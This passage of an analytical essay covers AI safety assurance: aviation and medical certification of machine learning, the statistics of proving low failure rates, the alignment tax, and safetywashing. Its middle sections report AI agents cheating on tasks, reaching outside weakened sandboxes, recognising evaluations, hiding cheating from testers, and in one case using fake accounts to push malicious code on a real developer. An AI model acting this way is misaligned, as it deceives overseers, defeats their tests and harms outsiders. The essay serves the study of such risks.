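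The guarantee depends on private information being labeled correctly, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents. They deliberately chose a narrow agent because, they write, a general-purpose agent is hard to secure: it does so many things that nobody can state its safety requirements precisely.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators also start with narrow functions, because some of their usual checks don't work on even a small neural network. Developers of ordinary flight software trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains that this tracing fails for a trained network, since nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Developers also normally check that their tests exercise every part of the code. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and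 Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a single input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so one test is enough for 100% coverage.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze before it flies, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. It expects to approve learned AI under existing regulations, with new methods where the old ones fail, and treats learning AI as a subject for research. It wants companies to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. It also tells them not to describe AI as if it were a person, because a pilot must not expect to reason with the system when it malfunctions, and the designer must remain responsible for it.

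In the first trial of this approach, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. This was a level D function, the second lowest of the FAA's five software levels. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and set out the network's operational design domain, as makers of self-driving cars do. The FAA then agreed in writing on how the company could show that the function met the regulations.

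Its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), decided to write general guidance before approving particular products. At first, it will accept machine learning only at level C or below, and only if developers have finished training the model on labelled examples before it enters service. The agency first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA 2026), and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, the agency published draft guidance covering reinforcement learning and operations with no person present (EASA 2026). Comments closed in August.

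Progress towards a common standard is slow. An international committee is writing one for machine learning in aircraft, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the members could not agree on guidance for A and B. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, one of the two bodies responsible, still listed the standard as under development in mid-2026. The FAA estimated in 2024 that regulators might have harmonised methods for the most critical learned systems in three to five years. In December 2025, Brazil's aviation regulator, Anac (2025), moved ahead on a single product, announcing a special condition for AI in aircraft when it approved a system for an Embraer aeroplane.

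The FAA thinks the committee behind the draft standard pays too much attention to how developers build a model and too little to the finished model. It wants companies to measure the model's error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the training data cover the whole range of valid inputs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise AI researchers for nearly the opposite fault. Evidently, people who certify aircraft also disagree about how much a good development process proves when the product is a neural network.

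### Medical devices and nuclear plants

Medical regulators have had to handle models that improve after they go on sale. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved device has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. The manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The maker of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might, for example, get permission to retrain it for new types of scanner, as long as it still detects a stated share of strokes in a fixed test. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and the agency issued final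 guidance on them for AI in December 2024.

Nuclear regulators are at an earlier stage. In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. It offers principles but creates no new requirements. The regulators expect existing engineering practice to remain the basis for safety. They ask for more care where a failure would have worse consequences or where the AI acts with less human involvement.

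### Whether a general assistant can be bounded

Collins could make its case for the altitude network partly because it could specify in advance the conditions the network would encounter. An aircraft has a maximum weight and a maximum altitude, and engineers can check that the training data cover the range within those limits. They can also check the network's answers against the slower conventional calculation it replaces. If the network suggests a poor altitude, the pilot can ignore it. Setting the boundaries still takes work, however. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA's approach depends on the operational design domain, but developers have little guidance on how to define one.

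A general assistant lacks all of these advantages. Its input is any text a person might write, which can't be bounded by minimum and maximum values. For many requests, no conventional calculation gives the right answer, and users who ask because they don't know the subject are poor judges of the reply. EASA suggests that regulators ask an applicant what its system should *not* be used for. A hospital could answer that in a page. The developer of a public assistant can list forbidden uses, but the list does not stop anyone from attempting them.

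One option is to limit what the assistant can do, whatever people ask of it. Doshi and colleagues' rules do this, and a company could apply similar rules to payments or file deletion. This approach is promising for harms caused by an action, because software can intercept the action. It helps much less with harmful advice, because the text itself is the danger and no simple rule separates a chemistry lesson from a harmful recipe.

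Developers can also make an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, it cannot do so in any setting, so its developer need not describe the settings where it might be used. This advantage explains why AI researchers started with capabilities, and the York critics give it too little credit. But the argument fails as soon as the model acquires the ability. The developer must then argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse what it can do, and both claims depend on who is using the model and what it is connected to.

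So a developer can make a safety case about particular hazards of a general assistant, but cannot yet show that the assistant is safe for whatever people do with it. A hospital can go further, because it can restrict the assistant to discharge letters and test it on the hospital's own records. It would also have to control when the model changes. The FAA requires a fresh assessment of each new version of a learned system, and the FDA allows only the changes in an authorised plan. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model every few months, the figure of one wrong dose in 500 letters will soon apply to a model the hospital no longer uses.

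## Whether a low failure rate can be shown for an AI model

The hospital's figure of one wrong dose in 500 letters came from a test, and a bigger test could support a lower figure. But a test that could show a failure rate as low as aviation regulators require would be far too large to be practical. An AI model may also behave differently in use than it does in a test.

### What a clean test record proves

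Suppose that a model makes a dangerous error with the same probability p on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no errors in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a record would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the upper limit on p satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

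$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the hospital checks 1,500 letters and finds no wrong dose, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 500. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, it would need to check three million letters and find no wrong dose.

The same rule applies to hours of running. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that even with ten thousand copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. They thought few projects could afford to test more than ten copies.

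Testing is easier for an AI developer, because copies of a model are cheap to run. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A program that receives one input a day, but can be run in a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 months of testing. A developer could run three million test conversations, but if the assistant then had 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 100 failures daily.

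Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this can take much longer than producing the answer. The test cases have to resemble real use, too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is always specific to the environment it is used in, and that nobody knew how to predict it for one environment from tests in another.

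Fixing the failures that testing finds brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent trouble show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew just under fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

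A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a long run without failures after the last repair. The problem is bigger for a neural network, because retraining it to remove one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere. Failure-free trials from before the retraining are then weaker evidence of a low failure rate.

### Aviation's partial answer

Aviation avoids the 340,000 years of testing by calculating a system's failure rate from those of its parts and, for software, by checking how developers worked. But Littlewood and Strigini note that the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours excludes software faults.

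Service history adds far more hours than any test, but still too few. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure at about 0.1 for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million flying hours. Even if the whole fleet retired without such a failure, its record would show only that the rate was below 3 in 100 million hours, which is 30 times the limit.

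They thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat every other risk numerically. They concluded that engineers could justify a lower rate by combining tests, design evidence and good practice, but not one as low as this. IEC 61508 has the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

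The aviation industry has not proved a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for its own software, so it is fairer to ask AI companies for design evidence as good as aviation's than for proof of that rate. AI companies would struggle to provide that evidence too, because training records contain little information about a finished model.

### Measured rates of misbehaviour

Testers have measured failure rates for AI models that are far above these limits. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat by getting a good score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ran from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios,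 according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The table sets some of these rates beside the safety integrity levels for protections that act on demand.

| Model | Misbehaviour | Rate | Level with a similar failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Cheating | 0.8% | SIL 2, barely |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating | 4.1% | SIL 1 |
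| Grok 4.7 | Cheating | 50.9% | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cheating | 62.8% | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Reaching outside the sandbox | 3.1% | SIL 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Reaching outside the sandbox | 21% | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reaching outside the sandbox | 39% | None |

The comparison is rough because the testers chose scenarios likely to provoke misbehaviour. A model could solve most of Anthropic's scenarios only by escaping. The rates should be much lower in ordinary use, and some evidence suggests they are. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said its monitoring found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, compared with 21% in the weakened sandbox. The two figures cover different kinds of action, and the lower one includes only actions that the monitoring detected.

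However, a safety integrity level is also a conditional figure. A shut-off valve at SIL 1 may fail in up to one in ten of the emergencies that require it, but most days there is no emergency. A model's disposition not to cheat is similar, because it is needed only when a task makes cheating tempting. How often that happens in ordinary work is not known. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that it happens "many times a day", and Gray Swan wants a cheating rate very close to zero. If an agent faced 20 such tasks a day, even a rate of 0.8% would mean cheating about once a week.

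The number of scenarios matters as well. Running one scenario a thousand times provides a lot of information about that scenario but little about others. If a model never cheated in 25 scenarios picked at random from all those it might encounter, it could still cheat in about 11% of the rest.

All these rates also depend on noticing the misbehaviour. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its hacking tests. Every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, although none had been prompted to. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, because they did not reliably admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time. If a checker misses half of all failures at random, the upper limit on the failure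 rate after n apparently clean trials rises from 3/n to 6/n. Clean trials provide no evidence about the rate of any kind of failure that the checker always misses.

### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n rule assumes that the system behaves the same way under test as in service. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to do so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

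Suppose, pessimistically, that a model behaves well whenever it considers that it might be in a test. Of 1,000 trials without a failure, only the 40 in which it had no such thought would then be evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper limit on its failure rate would be about 7%, rather than the 0.3% the tester thought. The real loss of evidence is probably smaller, because a model may consider the possibility without believing it, or believe it and act no differently. It is unclear how much smaller.

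Anthropic has tried to measure part of this. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The judge flagged this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36% for three other recent Claude models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), who complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because without that estimate a reader cannot correct the 3.1%.

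A model that believes it is being tested may behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or it may take fewer precautions because it thinks nothing around it is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

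AISI had a similar incident with Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's hacking safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models recognising that they were being tested.

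That disagreement affects how to read the table above. The rate in the weakened sandbox fell from 39% to 3.1% in a few versions of Mythos, but Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic itself says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### Protections that fail together

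If no single protection can be shown to fail rarely enough, a developer can combine several and multiply their failure rates. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much the result depends on whether the protections fail independently. Ten independent protections that each fail one time in ten all fail together once in ten billion times, but if whatever defeats one defeats them all, they fail together one time in ten, as often as a single protection would.

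Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can greatly increase how often all ten protections fail together. Suppose that a tenth of each protection's failures come from one shared cause, as with the sensor on the chemical tank. That cause alone makes all ten fail once in every 100 demands, which is a hundred million times the rate calculated by assuming that they fail independently.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour. They found that three techniques that developers can easily add to existing models share almost all their weaknesses. These are RLHF, its variant with an AI judge, and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three start from the same kind of pretrained model and assume that judging an answer is easier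 than producing it.

The techniques that seemed to share fewer weaknesses would carry a much higher alignment tax. One is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Another is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks each hard task into parts for weaker AI systems to solve. Dung and Mai also see promise in pairing debate between AI models before a human judge with direct changes to a model's internal representations, two methods with different weaknesses and a moderate alignment tax.

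The analysis is exploratory, as they say. The entries are their own judgements about what might defeat each technique, and they did not measure how often two techniques fail on the same input. Their judgements are also not entirely consistent. They conclude that iterated amplification avoids the weaknesses of the methods with a low alignment tax, but say earlier that it may be prone to deception and collusion. Still, anyone who wants to multiply the techniques' failure rates together must show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written versions of a program. Engineers cannot establish by experiment that the versions fail independently at very low rates, because they would have to observe failures that are too rare to test for.

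### Estimates in place of failure statistics

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, want to apply the nuclear industry's method for assessing the risk of rare accidents to general-purpose models. They explain that the usual inputs are missing because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and because the system may fail in ways that no analyst anticipated.

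Their method therefore begins with aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access. Assessors trace how each could lead, step by step, to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. For the risk that a model gets at sensitive information, analysts might list possible routes of attack while testers find out which ones work. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

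The numbers in an AI risk assessment are assessors' judgements, informed by tests where there are any. They look like the NRC's figure of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, but the NRC can check much of its arithmetic against maintenance records. Nuclear assessments contain judgement too, so the difference is partly one of degree. AI assessments seem most useful for ranking risks and exposing assumptions that others can dispute. It would be a mistake to compare their totals with a limit of 10⁻⁹, or to treat an estimate as more precise than the disagreement between two careful assessors allows.

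### Evidence other than tests

Some evidence does not depend on counting failures. Wisakanto and colleagues say the most dependable assurances will be those developers can prove. Proof seems possible only for harms that a simple rule can describe, such as the calendar agent's leaks.

Records of actual use could give AI developers evidence about failure rates, as service history does in aviation. They would accumulate much faster, since a popular model handles more requests in a day than testers could write in a year. But failures are hard to find in these records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorised access and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that a first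 pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from tests and training, so the scan is weaker evidence about customers' use than its size suggests.

A model might do well on a test because it is disposed to behave well or because it recognises the test. More trials of the same kind cannot show which, but better tools for reading the model's internal states might. Anthropic already uses such tools in its assessments, though interpretations of internal states also need checking.

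A developer or customer can also choose uses in which a modest failure rate is enough. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The hospital could likewise accept a modest failure rate for its discharge letters. It could run the model and the checking program together on 30,000 letters and count the wrong doses that get past both, instead of multiplying their separate error rates. If it found none, it could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one letter in 10,000 reaches a doctor with a wrong dose. This claim would not depend on the two failing independently, because the count would include errors with a shared cause, such as a dose copied from an outdated prescription record. To catch those errors, whoever does the counting would have to check the doses against something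 other than that record.

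## The positions on the alignment tax

A developer that tests a model thoroughly and trains it to refuse dangerous requests spends time and money that a less careful competitor can put into a better product. Some researchers consider this alignment tax one of the main dangers in AI development. Others think the benefits of alignment cover its cost, and a few critics call the tax a myth. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about which two models to compare.

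### If competitors can skip the tax

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to make the classic argument that the tax is dangerous. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

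Two teams that know each other's skill are enough to follow the logic. Let s be the leader's precautions, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no disaster), and suppose that full precautions cost one unit of progress. The leader is 0.2 units ahead. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If the other team wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. The team behind can win only by taking slightly fewer precautions than s − 0.2. This is better for it than losing whenever

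$$s - 0.2 > (1-e)\,s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s > \frac{0.2}{e}$$

The leader therefore cannot take more than 0.2/e of the possible precautions without risking losing the race. If the teams are complete enemies (e = 1), it takes only a fifth of them, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the chance is 60%. If e is 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win. No team is reckless by temperament, and the leader would like to be more careful.

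*Racing to the Precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Extra teams matter because they shrink the best team's lead over the next. If skills are random and every level within some range is equally likely, that lead averages a third of the range with two teams but a sixth with five.

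More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other. One reason is that a team that learns it is just behind knows that a small cut in precautions would put it ahead. The EA Forum's entry on the *AI race* points out that if this finding became widely known, teams might become more secretive, which would make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

Paul Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax, paying it or reducing it, both fit this model. Armstrong and colleagues fix the price of precautions. If full precautions cost t units of progress instead of one, the same reasoning gives

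$$s = \frac{\text{lead}}{t \times e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Halving the tax therefore does as much good as halving the enmity. With complete enemies and a lead of 0.2, either change doubles the leader's precautions from 0.2 to 0.4.

According to markovial and Dakara, paying the tax means that companies and governments are willing to bear the extra cost and wait until a system is aligned. This is hard for one company to do alone in a race. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses several ways to reduce the tax instead. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* divides them into two groups: speeding up the development of kinds of AI that are already easier to align, and finding ways to align the kinds that companies are building anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favoured something like the first, hoping to understand intelligence well enough to build an AI that would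 be easier to align. RLHF is an example of the second.

The commercial pressure in the model is easy to recognise in 2026. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions, and had to keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. But the leading companies were also proposing more independent oversight. The leading company in the race model would have good reason to do the same, because a rule that binds every team lets it be careful without losing. Others told Mills that companies already have a reason to make their products safe because they could be sued or prosecuted, an incentive the model leaves out.

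### Customers who want aligned models

The race model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that developers may have to make their AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. If precautions don't slow a team down, or even speed it up, no team gains by cutting them, and even bitter enemies will take them.

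*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, develops this idea from the premise that the pressure to build more capable AI is too strong to resist. It argues that the best safety technique would therefore also make models more capable, since even companies that don't care about safety would have to adopt it to stay competitive. The post's main example is RLHF. Every leading AI company uses it, and GPT-4 is both more useful and better behaved than the raw model OpenAI made it from.

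Many alignment researchers seem open to this view. The people behind the post surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 65% disagreed that advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than they were.

The post also discusses more speculative possibilities, such as building something like human empathy into an AI system so that it automatically takes people's interests into account in its decisions. This might make the system both safer and better at working with people, but the post describes no system in which it has done so. Trade-offs would also remain, according to the post. A technique with a negative tax gives a developer better options than before, but the developer may still have to choose between a slightly more capable version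 and a slightly safer one.

One commenter replied that RLHF makes the problem worse because it hides failures of alignment. It trains a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. People then see good behaviour and conclude the problem is nearly solved, while the failures they cannot recognise remain. On this view, the popularity of RLHF is itself a large alignment tax. The commenter added that developers can use the same method to train either a moderator that removes spam accounts or a more persuasive spammer, and that the spammer is easier to make.

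The reply was that models without such training would explain to anyone who asked how to make anthrax or a bomb. Preventing that is a real benefit, so "worse" is hard to defend for current models. But the commenter is right about what a test score leaves out. If training removes only the dangerous answers that people notice, a company can record a negative tax now and discover the remaining problems later. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of their cheating, which shows that a developer can reward bad behaviour without noticing.

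A low tax also doesn't guarantee that companies will take the precaution. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies safeguards for AI models, told Shapira in 2026 that three notorious failures had simple, well-understood causes. The failures were a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to a dangerous degree, the chatbot Grok's praise of Hitler, and Grok's later creation of undressed images of people at other users' request. Casper thought researchers had understood the first two problems well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent them, and that preventing the third required only stricter limits on what users could do. He may underestimate what the companies gained from more agreeable or less restricted products. If they gained nothing, they failed to take precautions that carried almost no tax.

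### When a negative tax speeds up AI

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute and the author of a book on neural networks, agrees that much alignment work helps companies sell their products, but he sees this as a reason for concern. In *Which Future?* (2026), he calls such work "market-supplied safety" and compares it to the care companies take to stop toasters from electrocuting customers. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this embarrassment encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop better ways of controlling what a model says.

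In an earlier essay, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that RLHF was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT because it made the chatbot polite, and therefore acceptable to users, governments and the media. ChatGPT's success then set off a race among companies with enormous sums to spend. Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, published an essay in 2023 about whether its effects had been good, which Nielsen found thoughtful but unconvincing.

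Nielsen's deeper worry is that a sufficiently capable AI will discover dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a new virus, whether or not it obeys its developers. Training one model to withhold such knowledge doesn't help for long if an army or a careless company builds another that reveals it. He cites an experiment in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. He points out that people control fire with fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes rather than by making matches safe, and that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures by 2014. He wants comparable defences against what AI may discover, but expects the market to supply too few of them because it works poorly when harm takes years to appear or falls on people who did not buy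 the product.

If Nielsen is right, a negative tax has both a benefit and a drawback. Companies willingly take the precautions that improve their products, but those precautions also bring more powerful models sooner. Precautions that help only outsiders still cost money, and companies still don't pay for them. Nielsen says that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong.

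His conclusion depends on how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of alignment work, but he gives no estimate of this. If a company would have found another way to make its chatbot polite a few months later, RLHF did little to speed up the race. Casper reaches a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. He supports a pause in AI development, and would also stop research into aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he worries about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI.

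Nielsen also gives the market too much credit for aviation safety. The deputy head of safety at a major airline once told him that, if he could make one change, he would turn the passenger seats to face backwards. This would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't do it because passengers hate it. Nielsen takes the story as a sign of strong market demand for safety in aviation, but it is also a small example of customers rejecting a safety measure. Many of aviation's more expensive precautions exist because the FAA requires them.

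### An unsafe product as an unfinished one

Haimes and Krawczuk, who host the podcast muckrAIkers, reject the idea of an alignment tax. In their August 2025 episode, *The Co-opting of Safety*, they spend about sixteen minutes on what they call the "Alignment Tax myth", as part of a discussion of how alignment differs from real safety engineering. At the start of the next episode, *AI Safety for Who?*, they said that the prominent versions of AI safety are branding for work that makes AI systems better and gives the owners finer control over them. If so, a company that does "safety" work is just developing its product, and it makes little sense to describe the cost as a sacrifice.

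Haimes and Krawczuk also argue that alignment can cause harm. To check whether a model shares human values, developers compare its behaviour with a person's, so they train it to sound like a person. In RLHF, they also train it to give answers that people like. The hosts blame this combination for chatbots that flatter vulnerable users and encourage their delusions. Haimes is more cautious than his co-host, noting that mental health crises have many causes and preferring to call the chatbot a trigger. If they are right, alignment harms users in a way that no measurement of a model's capability would include.

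Safety engineers have a simpler objection to the word "tax". A car without brakes is lighter and cheaper than a car with them, but no manufacturer treats the difference as a tax, because a car without brakes isn't finished. If a product's specification includes safety requirements, an unsafe version doesn't meet the specification, however well it does on other tests, and the cost of safety is part of the cost of making the product.

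This is a good rule for deciding what a company should be allowed to sell, but it does not describe well a market where customers can buy a less safe product from a competitor. An airline cannot save money by flying passengers in an uncertified aircraft, so its competitors face little pressure from that option. But a business can often choose an AI model with weaker safeguards, and the developer that loses the customer loses revenue. Engineers also accept that safety costs money, and somebody has to decide when another precaution is no longer worth its cost.

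### Which model to compare with

Some of the disagreement over the alignment tax would disappear if everyone stated which comparison they had in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases an assistant that scores 70 on a set of general tests, while its base model scores 60. Another version, trained only to be helpful with no attempt to prevent harmful answers, scores 72. If the company had spent its safety budget on capability instead, the model could have reached 75.

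| Alternative to the released model | Score | Tax | What the tax measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | −10 | The effect of all post-training |
| Version trained only to be helpful | 72 | 2 | The effect of safety training |
| Version with the safety budget spent on capability | 75 | 5 | Everything the company gave up for safety |

All three figures are correct. The base model gained 12 points from helpfulness training and lost 2 from safety training, for a total tax of −10. When *The case for a negative alignment tax* compares GPT-4 with its base model, it credits alignment with all 12 points. This is fair if "alignment" means getting a model to do what its users ask, but misleading if the question is whether training a model to refuse requests such as help with a bomb makes it worse.

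Commenters on the post made the same point. One thought that if developers told the people judging a model's answers to reward only helpfulness, the model's capabilities would probably improve rather than suffer. This commenter noted that people using their own standards will probably reward both decency and usefulness, so separating the two takes slightly more work. Another argued that a company bears an alignment tax whenever it knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability, which is the reasoning behind the last row of the table.

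For the race argument, the helpful version matters most. A competitor who wanted to skip the tax would never release the base model, because few people would buy it, but would release the version that scores 72, or the one that scores 75 if it could get there in time. A reported tax of −10 therefore does not show whether a developer is at a disadvantage. But a bank may prefer an assistant that scores 70 and rarely embarrasses it to one that scores 72 and sometimes does, in which case the safer model would win in the market despite its lower score.

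None of these comparisons shows how hard it will be to align much more capable systems, which was Christiano and Yudkowsky's main worry. Scores on current models cannot settle that question. Another commenter observed that alignment research may make today's AI more useful on average even if a safe version of a transformative AI remains much harder to build than a dangerous one.

### Safetywashing

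A tax can also look negative when a safety test partly measures capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, examined how common this is. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, so they used it as each model's capability score.

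Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their scores on various safety tests, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They arranged every test so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability in chat models |
|---|---|---|
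| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking behaviour in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

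The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA and ETHICS measured capability as much as safety. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. They give the example of Google DeepMind reporting a model's results on a version of a bias test that has a 76.8% correlation with capability. The test's designers had included that version only for comparison.

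Suppose the company with the invented scores also reports that its assistant scores 62 on a truthfulness test, up from 50 for the base model, while its general score rose from 60 to 70. If models with a general score of 70 usually get about 62 on the truthfulness test, the truthfulness gain is not evidence that the company's safety work did anything. Training a larger model might have produced the same two gains. To show a negative tax, the company would need a model that is safer than others of the same ability and more capable than it would have been without the safety work.

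Companies that spend the most on computing may also spend the most on alignment, and this alone could produce the correlation across models by making their models better on both kinds of test. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench among base models, which had not been through alignment training.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. Ren and colleagues used two standard measures of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, one measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other 20.1%. A company could therefore report a large safety gain or almost none from the same improvement in accuracy, depending on the measure it chose.

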